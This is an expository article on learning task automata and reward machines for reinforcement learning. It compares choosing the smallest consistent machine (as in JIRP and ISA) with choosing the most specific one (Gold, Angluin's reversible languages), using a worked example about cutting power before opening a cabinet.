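# Smallest or most specific: choosing among the task automata that fit an agent's experience

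## Task automata and the choice that data leave open

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that tracks an agent's progress through a task. It reads events one at a time, changes state in response, and identifies the sequences that complete the task. Researchers use task automata mostly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and mostly for tasks in which order matters. For example, an agent may earn a reward for fetching a coffee and then walking to an office, but nothing for walking to the office first, although it reaches the same office either way.

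An engineer can write the automaton by hand, or an agent can learn it from a record of its own episodes. But many automata fit any finite record and differ on sequences outside it, so no amount of computing power can determine from the record alone which one is correct.

### Traces, automata and reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the coffee task as its running example. The agent moves around a grid with a coffee machine, an office and decorations that break if it steps on them, and it observes only its position. A labelling function maps each step to the high-level events that happened during it, such as "coffee picked up" or "decoration broken". A *trace* is the sequence of these events in one episode, together with the rewards the agent received or a label of success or failure. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*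 (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) sorts traces more finely, into goal traces, dead-end traces (the episode ended in failure) and incomplete traces (the task has neither succeeded nor failed yet).

The simplest task automaton is a deterministic finite automaton. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) defines it by an alphabet of events, a finite set of states, one initial state, a set of final (accepting) states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for every pair of state and event. The automaton reads a trace by starting in the initial state and following the transition for each event, and it accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Its *language* is the set of all traces it accepts. This set can be infinite even if the automaton has only two or three states, because a trace can repeat a loop any number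 of times.

A *reward machine* is a task automaton that also outputs a reward at each transition. The one for the coffee task stays in its initial state until the agent picks up coffee, then moves to a second state, where it outputs a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the episode with a reward of 0. Reward machines can express loops, sequences and conditions, but not unbounded counting.

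A machine is *consistent* with a record if it gives every recorded trace its recorded outcome. For a plain automaton, this means accepting the successes and rejecting the failures. For reward machines, *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) writes the condition as $H(\lambda)=\rho$, meaning that the machine $H$ must output exactly the recorded reward sequence $\rho$ when given the event sequence $\lambda$. A new trace that violates this condition is a *counterexample*.

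### How a machine steers an agent

An agent at the office door cannot tell from its position alone whether stepping inside will earn a reward. It also needs the machine's state, which it tracks by feeding each step's events into the machine. The reward is Markovian over pairs of position and machine state, meaning that the reward for the next step depends on the current pair and not on earlier history, so standard reinforcement learning works again.

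One common method, Q-learning for reward machines, keeps a separate value function for each machine state. The number $q_u(s,x)$ estimates the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, for taking action $x$ in environment state $s$ while the machine is in state $u$. Suppose the action takes the environment to $s'$ and the machine to $u'$, with reward $r$. The agent then shifts its estimate some way towards

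$$r + \gamma \max_{x'} q_{u'}(s',x'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Picking up coffee pays nothing in itself. But it moves the machine into a state whose value function promises 1 at the office, and that promise flows back, discounted, to the actions that lead to the coffee machine. When it acts, the agent consults the value function of the current machine state and mostly takes the action with the highest value.

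The agent also learns from each step about machine states it is not in. The machine's two functions give the next machine state and the reward that the same physical step would have produced from every other machine state, so the agent can update all its value functions at once. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent wanders into the office before it has any coffee. It earns no reward but learns how to reach the office, which it will need to do later. If the values are stored in a table and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the method converges to an optimal policy. The agent can also compute the value of each machine state from the machine alone and add small bonuses for progress.

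That optimality is relative to the machine. In the procedure of Xu and colleagues, the agent has to learn the machine as well. It uses the reward it actually received to update the value function of the current state, and the machine's predictions to update the value functions of the other states. A wrong transition can therefore enter the value functions as imagined experience before the agent has tried anything like it. The agent pursues the rewards that the machine predicts, including those that do not exist, and has no reason to pursue rewards that the machine fails to predict.

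### The power and the cabinet

Let event a be "cut the power" and event b be "open the cabinet". The true task is one or more a followed by a single b: the power must go off first, cutting it again does no harm, and then the agent opens the cabinet once. The agent does not know this. Its record holds two successes, ab and aab, and no failures. (Some learners, among them Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, can first collapse runs of identical events to save computation. That would turn aab into ab, so the example keeps the repeats.)

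Two machines at opposite extremes fit this record. The first has a single state, which is accepting, and every event leads back to it. It therefore accepts every sequence of events, including ab and aab.

The other extreme is the *prefix tree*, which has one state for each distinct beginning of a recorded trace. To build it, Toro Icarte and colleagues take the traces one by one, follow each down from the root, and add a branch whenever the next event has no branch yet. The traces ab and aab give the following tree.

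- Start: nothing has happened yet. Event a leads to state A.
- A: the agent has cut the power once. Event b leads to AB, and another a leads to AA.
- AB: the trace so far is ab. This state is accepting, and no branch leaves it.
- AA: the agent has cut the power twice. Event b leads to AAB.
- AAB: the trace so far is aab. This state is accepting too, and again no branch leaves it.

Any event without a branch, such as b at Start or a third a at AA, leads to a sixth state, a rejecting state with no way out. In *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021), the defining property of a prefix-tree automaton is that it accepts all the positively labelled words in the sample and no others. Such an automaton always exists, and its size grows only in proportion to the data. However, *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that it does not generalise to new strings.

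Merging states of the tree produces machines between these extremes. Merging AA into A turns the second a into a loop. The two accepting states then merge as well, and the machine accepts one or more a followed by b, which is the true task. Merging Start into A instead puts the loop at the beginning, so the machine accepts any number of a, including none, followed by b. Both machines fit the record, but the second has one state fewer and allows the agent to open the cabinet with the power on.

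| Machine | States, counting the rejecting one | Sequences accepted, out of the 31 with at most four events | b alone | aaab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | 6 | 2 | rejects | rejects, wrongly |
| One or more a, then b (true task) | 4 | 3 | rejects | accepts |
| Any number of a, then b | 3 | 4 | accepts, wrongly | accepts |
| Everything | 1 | 31 | accepts, wrongly | accepts |

The table shows two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* is a trace that the machine accepts but the true task does not allow, like b alone. A *false rejection* is a trace that the machine rejects but the true task allows, like aaab. The accept-everything machine never makes a false rejection, and the prefix tree never makes a false acceptance if the record is correct. A machine between these two may make both mistakes. For example, one that accepts any sequence of two or three events ending in b fits the record,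 but it accepts bb and rejects aaab. The number of wrong sequences is a poor measure of the damage. The machine in the third row gets only one sequence wrong among sequences of every length, but that mistake puts a hand into a live cabinet.

Recording the reward at each step excludes some machines but does not settle the choice. The two successes become 0, 1 for ab and 0, 0, 1 for aab, which rules out a machine in which the task is done from the start. But a reward machine with a single state that gives 0 for every a and 1 for every b reproduces all five rewards, and it predicts a reward of 1 for opening the cabinet straight away.

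### Why the record does not settle it

A single recorded failure on b would eliminate both machines in the lower half of the table, but records often contain no failures. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) notes that observing a failure in a medical device or self-driving car may mean injuring a patient or hitting a pedestrian. An observer of a black-box system sees only what it does, never what it cannot do. The paper calls learning from successes alone ill-posed, since the one-state automaton always fits and the smallest language that fits contains only the recorded examples. Bordais and Neider dismiss both extremes as giving no insight into the data.

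A reinforcement learner is better placed in principle because it can try things. But Parac and colleagues observe that when a policy already exploits a machine, its traces cluster around near-optimal paths, so the agent may collect successes along one route and never see the dead ends or the alternatives. For example, an agent that has found that ab succeeds will mostly produce more traces of ab.

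Some of the disagreement between machines is harmless. Xu and colleagues note that several reward machines can encode the same reward function and differ only on event sequences that the environment does not permit. If a mechanical interlock kept the cabinet shut while the power was on, no trace could begin with b, and a machine's predictions for such traces would not matter. Disagreement does matter for untried orders that the agent could carry out. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, require a learned machine to predict rewards correctly for all feasible histories. A finite record covers only some of these, so the learner needs its own rule for choosing among machines that differ on the rest.

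The agent needs a rule for choosing which of the machines that fit the record equally well to act on. One rule takes a consistent machine with the fewest states, which in the example is the accept-everything machine or its one-state reward-machine counterpart. Another takes the machine that permits as little as possible beyond the record, which is the prefix tree unless the learner restricts the class of candidates. Neither rule picks the true task from these two traces.

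The question changes somewhat if the agent's observations also leave out facts it needs in order to act. Wu and colleagues describe a building in which the agent must visit one room before sitting on a sofa in another, and needs a key to enter the first. Two states, one for before the visit and one for after, are enough to predict every reward correctly, but a machine with only these states is too small to act on because it doesn't track whether the agent has the key. This problem doesn't arise in the cabinet example, where the candidates differ in what they permit and the agent lacks no other information.

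### Two meanings of "conservative"

A "conservative" task automaton here is one that permits little beyond the data. In learning theory, the word has an older, different meaning. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, call a learner conservative if it changes its guess only when new data contradict that guess. They trace this definition in part to the computer scientist Dana Angluin. It restricts when a learner changes its guess, but not which guess it makes. A learner that starts with the accept-everything machine and sees only successes never changes its guess, so it is conservative in the older sense even though it is as permissive as a learner can be. The procedure of Xu and colleagues also keeps its machine until a counterexample appears, but that machine is always a smallest one.

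The two senses are connected when a learner sees only successes. If its guess accepts everything the true task allows and something more, no further success can contradict that guess, so a learner that waits for a contradiction will keep it forever and fail. A learner that is conservative in the older sense *and* succeeds on every language in its class therefore never makes such a guess along the way. The same concern motivates what Lange and colleagues call the subset principle, which tells the learner to guess the least language, by set inclusion, that fits the data so far. However, Lange and Zeugmann proved that some learner can identify certain families of languages from successes alone, but no learner can identify them if it must wait for a contradiction before changing its guess.

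## The case for the smallest machine

The usual argument for the smallest machine is Occam's razor, the principle of first trying the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Xu and colleagues describe their rule in these terms. Their agent learns a reward machine and a policy together, always acting on a machine with the fewest states among those consistent with its experience. They prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy under certain conditions, and they call minimality crucial to that guarantee.

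A small machine also gives the agent less to learn, because the agent keeps one value function per machine state. With few states, the machine has to treat many event sequences alike, which gives the agent predictions about orders it has never tried. Many of these predictions may be wrong, as the accept-everything machine in the cabinet example is wrong about nearly every sequence. The approach relies on correction, which happens when the agent acts on a wrong prediction and produces a trace that refutes it.

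### Learning the machine and the policy together

Xu and colleagues named their procedure JIRP, for joint inference of reward machines and policies. It starts with some initial machine and an empty store of counterexamples, and then repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs one episode on the current machine. It mostly takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one, and it notes the events and the rewards it receives.
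2. It feeds the events to the machine and compares the machine's rewards with the real ones. If they match, it keeps the machine and starts the next episode.
3. If they differ, it adds the trace to the store.
4. It infers a new machine, one with the fewest states among all those that reproduce every trace in the store.
5. It resets its value functions and goes on with the new machine.

Because the store holds only counterexamples, a new machine can mispredict a trace that an older machine predicted correctly. If it does, the trace enters the store the next time it occurs.

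Step 4 takes the most computation. Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most $k$ states exists is NP-complete, so the known exact methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. Xu and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. Starting at $k=1$, they write a formula that has a solution exactly when some $k$-state machine fits the store, and they raise $k$ by one until the solver finds a solution. That solution gives a machine with the fewest states. If several machines of that size fit, the procedure uses whichever one the solver returns.

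In the cabinet example, the one-state reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for every b fits a store of ab and aab. An agent that relies on it goes straight to the cabinet, opens it with the power on, whatever the consequences, and receives 0. Once the trace b is added to the store, no one-state machine can reproduce all three traces, because it would have to give b rewards of both 0 and 1. The next machine therefore has two states.

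### What the proof takes from minimality

The convergence proof uses the sequence of machines $H_0, H_1, \dots$ that JIRP infers. Let $A$ be the true machine and $|H|$ the number of states of $H$.

- The true machine fits every counterexample, because the environment generated the rewards. It is therefore always among the candidates, and a smallest candidate cannot have more states than it has: $|H_i| \le |A|$.
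- The sizes never fall. If $H_{i+1}$ had fewer states than $H_i$, it would also have fitted the earlier, smaller store, and $H_i$ would not have been a smallest machine.
- No machine comes back. Each $H_i$ was wrong about some trace, and every later machine gets that trace right.

With a finite set of events and rewards, only finitely many machines have at most $|A|$ states. JIRP must therefore eventually stop changing its machine.

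The rest of the proof shows that the final machine is correct wherever it matters. Suppose it disagrees with $A$ on some event sequence that the agent could produce. Then the two also disagree on a fairly short one, with a length of at most

$$2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1)-1,$$

where $|M|$ is the number of environment states. Because the agent sometimes acts at random, it gives every attainable sequence of this length a positive probability, and over unlimited episodes it will almost surely carry out each of them. It would then find a new counterexample and replace a machine that was supposed to be final, which is a contradiction. The final machine thus agrees with $A$ on every attainable sequence, and Q-learning on it converges to an optimal policy.

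This argument uses minimality only to cap the machine's size. A prefix tree would also eventually stop making mistakes on traces that fit into one episode, since there are finitely many of those and it never gets the same one wrong twice, but it would keep rejecting longer traces. With the cap, agreement on short traces carries over to long ones, because two machines of limited size that disagree on any trace must disagree on a short one. Given long enough episodes, the same argument works for any rule that bounds the machine's size, including one that picks the tightest machine within a size limit. Choosing the smallest machine has the advantage that the learner does not have to know the bound in advance.

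The other two conditions are demanding. With five environment states and a true machine of three states, the formula requires episodes of 255 steps. Xu and colleagues tested one environment with a 9 by 12 grid, and for 108 states the formula gives more than $10^{33}$ steps. They ran episodes of 1,000 steps. The exponential is a worst case that comes from converting the environment into a deterministic automaton, which may need a separate state for every set of environment states. Shorter episodes may well be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

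The agent must also try every attainable event sequence up to the required length, including the harmful ones. For the cabinet, that means opening it at least once with the power on. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound the number of episodes the agent needs before the machine stops changing.

### A faster variant and three case studies

SAT solving becomes too slow on large problems, so Xu and colleagues also adapted an older polynomial-time algorithm called RPNI (regular positive negative inference). It starts from the prefix tree of the stored traces, with the recorded reward on each transition, and tries to merge pairs of states. A merge can leave a state with two transitions for the same event, and the algorithm then merges their targets too, which keeps the machine deterministic. If the resulting machine contradicts a stored trace, RPNI undoes the merge and tries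 the next pair. When no more merges are possible, it sends all missing transitions to a sink state with a fixed but arbitrary reward.

Every merge removes states and adds behaviour that the tree did not have, so the variant generalises in the same direction as the exact method. But it makes merges in the order it finds them, and an early merge can block a better one. The result may have more states than necessary, and the cap on size and the convergence theorem no longer hold. Xu and colleagues report that the policies usually still converge to optimal ones. They also use two shortcuts that keep the convergence guarantee. The agent infers a new machine only after a batch of episodes, and it reuses value functions from the old machine for equivalent states in the new one.

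They tested this version in three simulated settings, with ten runs each.

| Setting | Longest episode | JIRP reaches optimal policies within | Two learners without a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (one task) | 100 steps | 100,000 training steps | near-zero reward for up to 2 million steps |
| Office (four tasks) | 1,000 steps | 150,000 training steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
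| Minecraft-style crafting (four tasks) | 400 steps | 400,000 training steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

(For the crafting tasks, the paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 50%.)

In the driving task, a car must reach a destination while obeying priority rules. At an intersection, it must stop for exactly one time unit if it is on an ordinary road and must not stop if it is on a priority road. It learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. In a typical run, the final machine differed from the true one but agreed with it on every event sequence that the car could produce.

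One of the two comparison learners was ordinary Q-learning with an extra bit for each event that recorded whether it had happened yet. These bits don't record the order of events or how many times each occurred. This is a serious handicap in an office task like "go to the office, fetch coffee, return to the office, then go to the mail room", where the agent must tell its second visit to the office from its first. The other comparison learner was hierarchical, with one controller that chose subtasks and neural networks that carried them out.

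The results are good evidence that an agent gains from learning a machine when order matters, but weak evidence for choosing the smallest one. All the runs used RPNI, which does not guarantee the smallest machine, and the experiments did not include a learner that built larger or stricter machines from the same traces.

### Subgoal automata

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, use only the smallest machine in their experiments. Their method, ISA (induction of subgoal automata), learns machines whose transitions carry conditions such as "coffee and not office", and the agent uses these conditions as subgoals. Each machine has one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for dead ends, and it never leaves either state once it enters.

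ISA begins with these two states, an initial state and no transitions. It infers nothing until the agent has succeeded once. In tasks with many dead ends, a learner that started earlier kept finding counterexamples that only refined the routes to failure, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues got better results by waiting. After the first success, ISA looks for a new automaton in any of the following cases:

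- the agent reaches the goal and the automaton is not in its accepting state;
- the agent reaches a dead end and the automaton is not in its rejecting state;
- the automaton has entered one of these two states and the episode is still going on.

The new automaton has to fit all the stored traces. ISA adds a state only if the solver finds that no automaton of the current size fits them all.

The resulting automaton is the smallest only for a given limit on how many alternative conditions may link one state to another. For the task "fetch coffee or mail, then go to the office", an automaton needs at least five states if the limit is one and four if it is two. Size therefore depends partly on the notation, which slightly weakens the appeal to Occam's razor.

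There are few counterexamples. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained the agent on 50 random layouts of a version of the office grid for 10,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 20 times. The table gives the average number of stored traces used to infer the final automaton and, in brackets, the total time spent inferring automata. By default, the learner considered only automata without cycles (apart from staying in the same state).

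| Task | Default | Cycles allowed | Only events relevant to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 8.7 (0.4 s) | 9.6 (0.5 s) | 6.4 (0.3 s) |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 29.0 (18.9 s) | 33.8 (775 s) | 16.1 (1.5 s) |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 54.9 (163 s) | 81.0 (1,962 s) | 30.9 (9.2 s) |

Successes make up a small part of these numbers. For the task of visiting four places, the average was 1.6 successes, 15.2 dead ends and 38.1 incomplete traces. An incomplete trace becomes a counterexample when the automaton classifies the episode as won or lost too early, so most of the corrections fixed this error. The counts rise with the length of the task. In a crafting world without dead ends, they ranged from 3.6 for a two-step task to 116.8 for a five-step one whose smallest automaton has eight states. The five-step average excludes 9 of the 20 runs, which exceeded the two-hour limit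 for a single inference.

Restricting the automata in advance saves both traces and time, as the table shows. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019), in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that the task with coffee and mail needed 46% fewer traces if the learner saw only the relevant events. Each irrelevant event is a possible subgoal that some trace has to rule out. Collapsing repeated observations saved even more time. Without it, inference for coffee and mail took 9,315 seconds instead of 19, and every run of the four-place task timed out. Allowing two alternative conditions between states instead of one similarly slowed inference, and only one run of the four-place task finished in time.

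But learning suffers when a restriction excludes the true task. In one variant, the agent drops its coffee whenever it steps on a decoration and has to go back for more, so a small automaton needs a cycle. When cycles were forbidden, ISA found an automaton in 10 of 20 runs, and in only 2 of 20 when the agent also had to deliver mail. When they were allowed, the results were similar to those for the ordinary tasks.

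When inference finished in time, agents that learned their automata performed about as well as agents that started with a handmade one. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also prove that ISA needs only finitely many corrections. Their proof requires a finite class of automata that contains the target, and a learner whose every automaton fits all earlier counterexamples, but it does not use minimality. This supports the reading above that the JIRP proof relies on bounded size.

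Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also show a case where choosing the smallest automaton goes wrong. In one grid, the agent cannot reach the office without first passing the coffee machine. Every trace that reaches the office therefore contains coffee, so no trace shows that the office alone is insufficient, and the smallest automaton leaves the coffee out. That automaton works in this grid but fails in any layout with a direct route to the office. This is one reason they trained on many layouts at once.

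Their second example is worse because more layouts would not help. If one of the events is "goal achieved", the smallest automaton just waits for that event. No trace can contradict this automaton, but it does not guide the agent to fetch coffee. Excluding it would require knowing that "goal achieved" cannot occur on its own, and an agent cannot observe an impossible trace. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest that an agent might infer such impossibilities from a learned model of the environment, but leave this to future work.

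### When the data are deep enough

All these difficulties come from limited data, and with enough data the choice of rule stops mattering. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) works out how much is enough in a different setting, where an observer watches an expert who follows a reward machine. The observer sees neither the rewards nor the machine's state, but knows the probability of each action the expert might take, given the expert's position and the history of events.

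If the expert acts differently at the same position after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. The observer collects all such pairs of histories and uses a SAT solver to search for a machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different states, trying one state first, then two, and so on. Finally, the observer looks for rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

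Let $|S|$ be the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ an upper limit on the size of the true machine. Shehab and colleagues prove that if the observer knows the policy for all histories of up to

$$|S| \cdot u_{\max}^2$$

events, the recovered machine is *policy-equivalent* to the true one. This means that the optimal policies for the two machines choose actions with the same probabilities after every history, however long. To see why a finite depth is enough, imagine running two candidate machines side by side in the environment. Together they have at most $|S| \cdot u_{\max}^2$ combined states, so a longer history must pass through one of these twice. Cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same combined state. Extra depth therefore rules out no candidate that has survived so far, and all the survivors within the size limit lead to the same behaviour. A learner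 could then pick any of them.

A much smaller depth can be enough to identify the machine. For a task of patrolling four rooms in order, with 16 cells and a four-state machine, the formula gives a depth of 256, but histories of up to six events left only six solutions, all of them the true machine with its states renamed.

In another example, a robot has to stack blocks in configuration a and then in b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. If it passes through d, it gets a small reward at once and then nothing more. The true machine has four states, including one for "finished" and one for "stuck". With histories of up to eight events, more than 1,000 four-state machines fitted the expert's policy, but only one three-state machine did, up to renaming of the states. Choosing the smallest machine therefore gave a unique answer, but one with fewer states than the true machine.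 The smallest machine merges "finished" and "stuck" because the expert acts at random in both, since its actions no longer affect its reward. The merged machine is still adequate for imitating the expert in the same environment, but it doesn't show whether the robot succeeded.

The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the policy after every attainable history up to the given depth, and Shehab and colleagues leave finite sets of demonstrations to future work. Their expert also takes every action with some positive probability, so its behaviour includes histories that a sensible expert would avoid. Like the exploration condition in JIRP, this assumption includes the traces that are hardest to get when mistakes have serious consequences.

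### The smallest machines for the cabinet

The cabinet example is small enough to list every smallest machine as each failure is added. The true task is still one or more a's followed by a single b. The record always includes the two successes ab and aab, and the machines are plain automata that accept or reject.

With no failures on record, the only smallest machine is the one-state machine that accepts everything. Suppose the agent then opens the cabinet straight away and fails, so b is recorded as a failure. One state is no longer enough, and exactly two machines with two states fit.

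One possibility is a machine whose initial state is rejecting and whose other state is accepting. Since b fails, b must leave the machine in its initial state. Since ab succeeds, a must lead to the accepting state and b must keep the machine there. Since aab succeeds, a second a must keep it there too. This fixes every transition, and the machine accepts any trace with at least one a. If the initial state is accepting instead, similar reasoning fixes every transition. This machine leaves its initial state on any event and returns on the next b.

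The first machine accepts ba, which means opening the cabinet and then cutting the power, and the second rejects it. Both have the same number of states and fit the same record, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The second is no safer, since it accepts bb, which means opening the cabinet twice without cutting the power.

The second machine also accepts the empty trace, so the task would count as done before it starts. If the record lists the empty trace as a failure, only the machine for "at least one a anywhere" remains. That machine accepts the trace with a single a, so if the record also lists that trace as a failure, the learner needs three states.

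Three states are still too few. The empty trace and the trace a must end in different rejecting states, because b is rejected and ab is accepted. The third state is therefore the accepting one, so b must end in one of the two rejecting states. If b returns the machine to the initial state, the machine treats bab like ab. If b leads to the same state as a, the machine treats bab like aab, and bb like ab. Every three-state solution therefore accepts bab, in which the agent opens the cabinet with the power on, cuts the power and opens the cabinet again. Half of these solutions also accept bb.

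Suppose, finally, that bab has failed as well. The smallest machines now have four states, which is the right number.

| Failures on record | States needed | Smallest machines that fit | Traces starting with b that they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | all of them |
| b | 2 | 2 | both accept bab; one also accepts ba, the other bb |
| b, empty trace | 2 | 1 | every one that contains an a |
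| b, empty trace, a | 3 | 24 | all 24 accept bab; 12 also accept bb |
| b, empty trace, a, bab | 4 | 216 | 196 of the 216 accept at least one |

Only one of the 216 machines in the last row is the true task, and a solver that looks for four states may return any of them. Only 20 reject every trace that begins with the cabinet open and the power on. Preferring the smallest machine therefore leaves many candidates tied even at the correct size. Below that size, it forces the learner to accept a dangerous order, because a machine with too few states merges histories that the true task keeps separate.

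ISA's separate state for dead ends would help if opening the live cabinet ended the episode. The trace b would then lead to a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves, so a single failure would rule out every trace that begins with b. The empty trace, a and aa would count as incomplete, and the smallest automaton that fits would be the true task, with success ending the episode. But if nothing happens when the agent opens the live cabinet and the episode continues, b is just another incomplete trace, and the smallest automaton accepts bab again.

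## The case for the most specific machine

A new success can show that a machine accepts too little, but not that it accepts too much. JIRP and ISA use failed attempts to correct a machine that accepts too much. A learner that has only successes, such as one that watches demonstrations or one whose failures would do too much harm, can't make that correction. It therefore has a reason to start with a narrow guess and widen it only when a new success requires it.

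Taken literally, this reasoning leads to the prefix tree, which never generalises. The case for the most specific machine therefore also requires restricting the class of candidates so that even the most specific one goes beyond the data.

### What successes alone can teach

E. Mark Gold set out the theory of this problem in 1967. In Gold's model, a learner receives more and more examples of an unknown language and revises its guess. It identifies the language "in the limit" if it eventually settles on a correct guess, although there may be no way to tell when it has done so. Latteux, Lemay and colleagues (2006), in *Identification of biRFSA languages*, use a stronger and more convenient definition. A learner identifies a family of languages if every language $L$ in the family has a finite *characteristic sample* $S_L$, such that the learner outputs $L$ whenever its data include $S_L$ and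 contain only examples from $L$.

Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify, from positive examples alone, a family that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. To prove it with the definition above, suppose a learner could, and let $L$ be an infinite language in the family and $S_L$ its characteristic sample. Given exactly the data $S_L$, the learner must answer $L$. But $S_L$ is a finite language, so it also belongs to the family, and a learner that has seen all of it must answer $S_L$, which contradicts the first answer because $L$ is infinite.

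Suppose that after some number of successes a learner concludes that the agent may cut the power any number of times before it opens the cabinet. The same successes also fit a task that allows only the traces seen so far, perhaps because the switch wears out. If that is the true task, no success will ever reveal the mistake. The regular languages, which are the languages that finite automata can accept, include all finite languages and many infinite ones, so no rule for choosing among automata can learn all of them from successes.

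The prefix tree is one response to this result. As *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* points out, a learner that always guesses exactly the examples seen so far identifies every finite language, because it eventually sees every example. It fails on every infinite language, such as the true task in the cabinet example.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which families are learnable. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) restates the condition: each language $L$ in the family needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set $T_L$ of its members that serves as a fingerprint. Precisely, the family must contain no language $L'$ with

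$$T_L \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess $L$ without the risk that the true language is a smaller one inside $L$. If $L is still wrong, the true language must contain something outside $L$, and a future success will reveal it. Without a tell-tale, any finite set of successes from $L$ would also fit some smaller candidate, and a learner that settled on $L$ might never correct a guess that is too wide. Tell-tales must also be computable, since Angluin showed that their existence alone is not enough. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes the condition as a guard against over-generalisation for learners that see no negative examples.

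The subset principle turns the same concern into a rule that a learner should guess the narrowest language that fits its examples. Biberauer and Roberts, in *The Return of the Subset Principle*, credit it to 1985 work by the linguist and computer scientist Robert Berwick. The linguist Barbara Lust cites an argument that the principle is necessary and sufficient for learning from positive evidence, but Lange and Zeugmann's result means that this cannot hold for every kind of learner.

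Gold's theorem interested linguists because children seem to learn grammar although nobody reliably tells them which sentences are wrong. Many cognitive scientists concluded from the theorem that children must have an innate restriction on the grammars they consider, though Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what it shows. A designer can supply such a restriction for an artificial agent, but it still has to come from something other than the agent's successes.

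More recent work studies easier versions of Gold's problem. In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), the learner may give a short list of guesses and needs only one of them to be right, which requires a weaker version of Angluin's condition. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports a result by Peng and colleagues for learners that also see the steps the machine takes to accept each example. With this extra information, learners can identify even languages far more complex than regular ones. An agent that sees only events and successes lacks this information, so it needs a restricted class.

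### Languages that are reversible

Angluin (1982), in *Inference of reversible languages*, proposed a series of such classes, one for each whole number $k$ from 0 up. A regular language is *k-reversible* if any two beginnings that share their last $k$ events and one successful continuation share all their successful continuations. When $k=0$, the beginnings don't need to share any final events, so one shared successful continuation is enough to make them interchangeable.

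*Learning Syntax by Automata Induction* (Berwick and Pilato, 1987) illustrates the idea with sentences, with words as the events. A learner with $k=0$ infers "John eats pies" from "Mary bakes cakes", "John bakes cakes" and "Mary eats pies". "Mary" and "John" share the continuation "bakes cakes", so they must also share "eats pies". The table shows what each learner adds as the examples arrive one by one.

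| New example | Added with k=0 | Added with k=1 | Added with k=2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary bakes cakes | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| John bakes cakes | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Mary eats pies | John eats pies | nothing | nothing |
| Mary bakes pies | John bakes pies, Mary eats cakes, John eats cakes | John bakes pies | nothing |
| Mary bakes | infinitely many, such as "Mary bakes pies cakes" | John bakes | nothing |

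With $k=1$ the learner compares only beginnings that end in the same word. "Mary bakes" and "John bakes" qualify, and they share the continuation "cakes", so the learner also accepts "John bakes pies". No example shows John eating anything, so the learner adds no sentences in which he eats.

The last row shows a problem that could also affect task automata. "Mary bakes" is a complete sentence and also the beginning of a longer one. With $k=0$, whatever can follow one complete sentence can follow any other, so the continuation can repeat indefinitely. Similarly, an agent whose record listed both ab and abb as successes would infer with $k=0$ that it may keep opening the cabinet indefinitely. This particular problem does not arise if the episode ends at the first success, because then no success is the beginning of another.

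Every k-reversible language is also reversible for all larger values of $k$, because the condition then applies to fewer pairs of beginnings. A larger $k$ therefore makes the learner generalize less. Once $k$ equals the length of the longest recorded trace, the learner does not generalize and returns the prefix tree.

### Angluin's merging algorithm

The algorithm starts from the prefix tree of the recorded successes. It uses the notion of a *k-leader* of a state, which is a sequence of $k$ events that can come immediately before the machine arrives in that state. The algorithm merges two states whenever one of these conditions holds:

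1. The same event leads from a single state to both of them. (An earlier merge can cause this, and the machine would otherwise stop being deterministic.)
2. They have a k-leader in common and are both accepting.
3. They have a k-leader in common, and the same event leads from both of them to the same state.

It stops when no pair of states meets any condition. Missing transitions lead to rejection, as in the prefix tree.

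RPNI, which Xu and colleagues used, makes any merge consistent with the recorded outcomes, whereas Angluin's algorithm makes only the merges required by the definition of the class. Two states that Angluin's algorithm merges must have the same continuations in any k-reversible language that contains all the recorded successes. Under condition 2, the two states stand for beginnings that are both already successes and have the same last $k$ events. These beginnings share the empty continuation, so k-reversibility means they must share all their continuations. Under condition 3, the two beginnings share at least one continuation that starts with the common event, so the same conclusion follows. Condition 1 concerns a single beginning followed by a single event, which can have only one set of continuations. Any k-reversible language that fits the successes therefore contains everything that the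 algorithm's machine accepts. When the algorithm stops, the machine's language is itself k-reversible.

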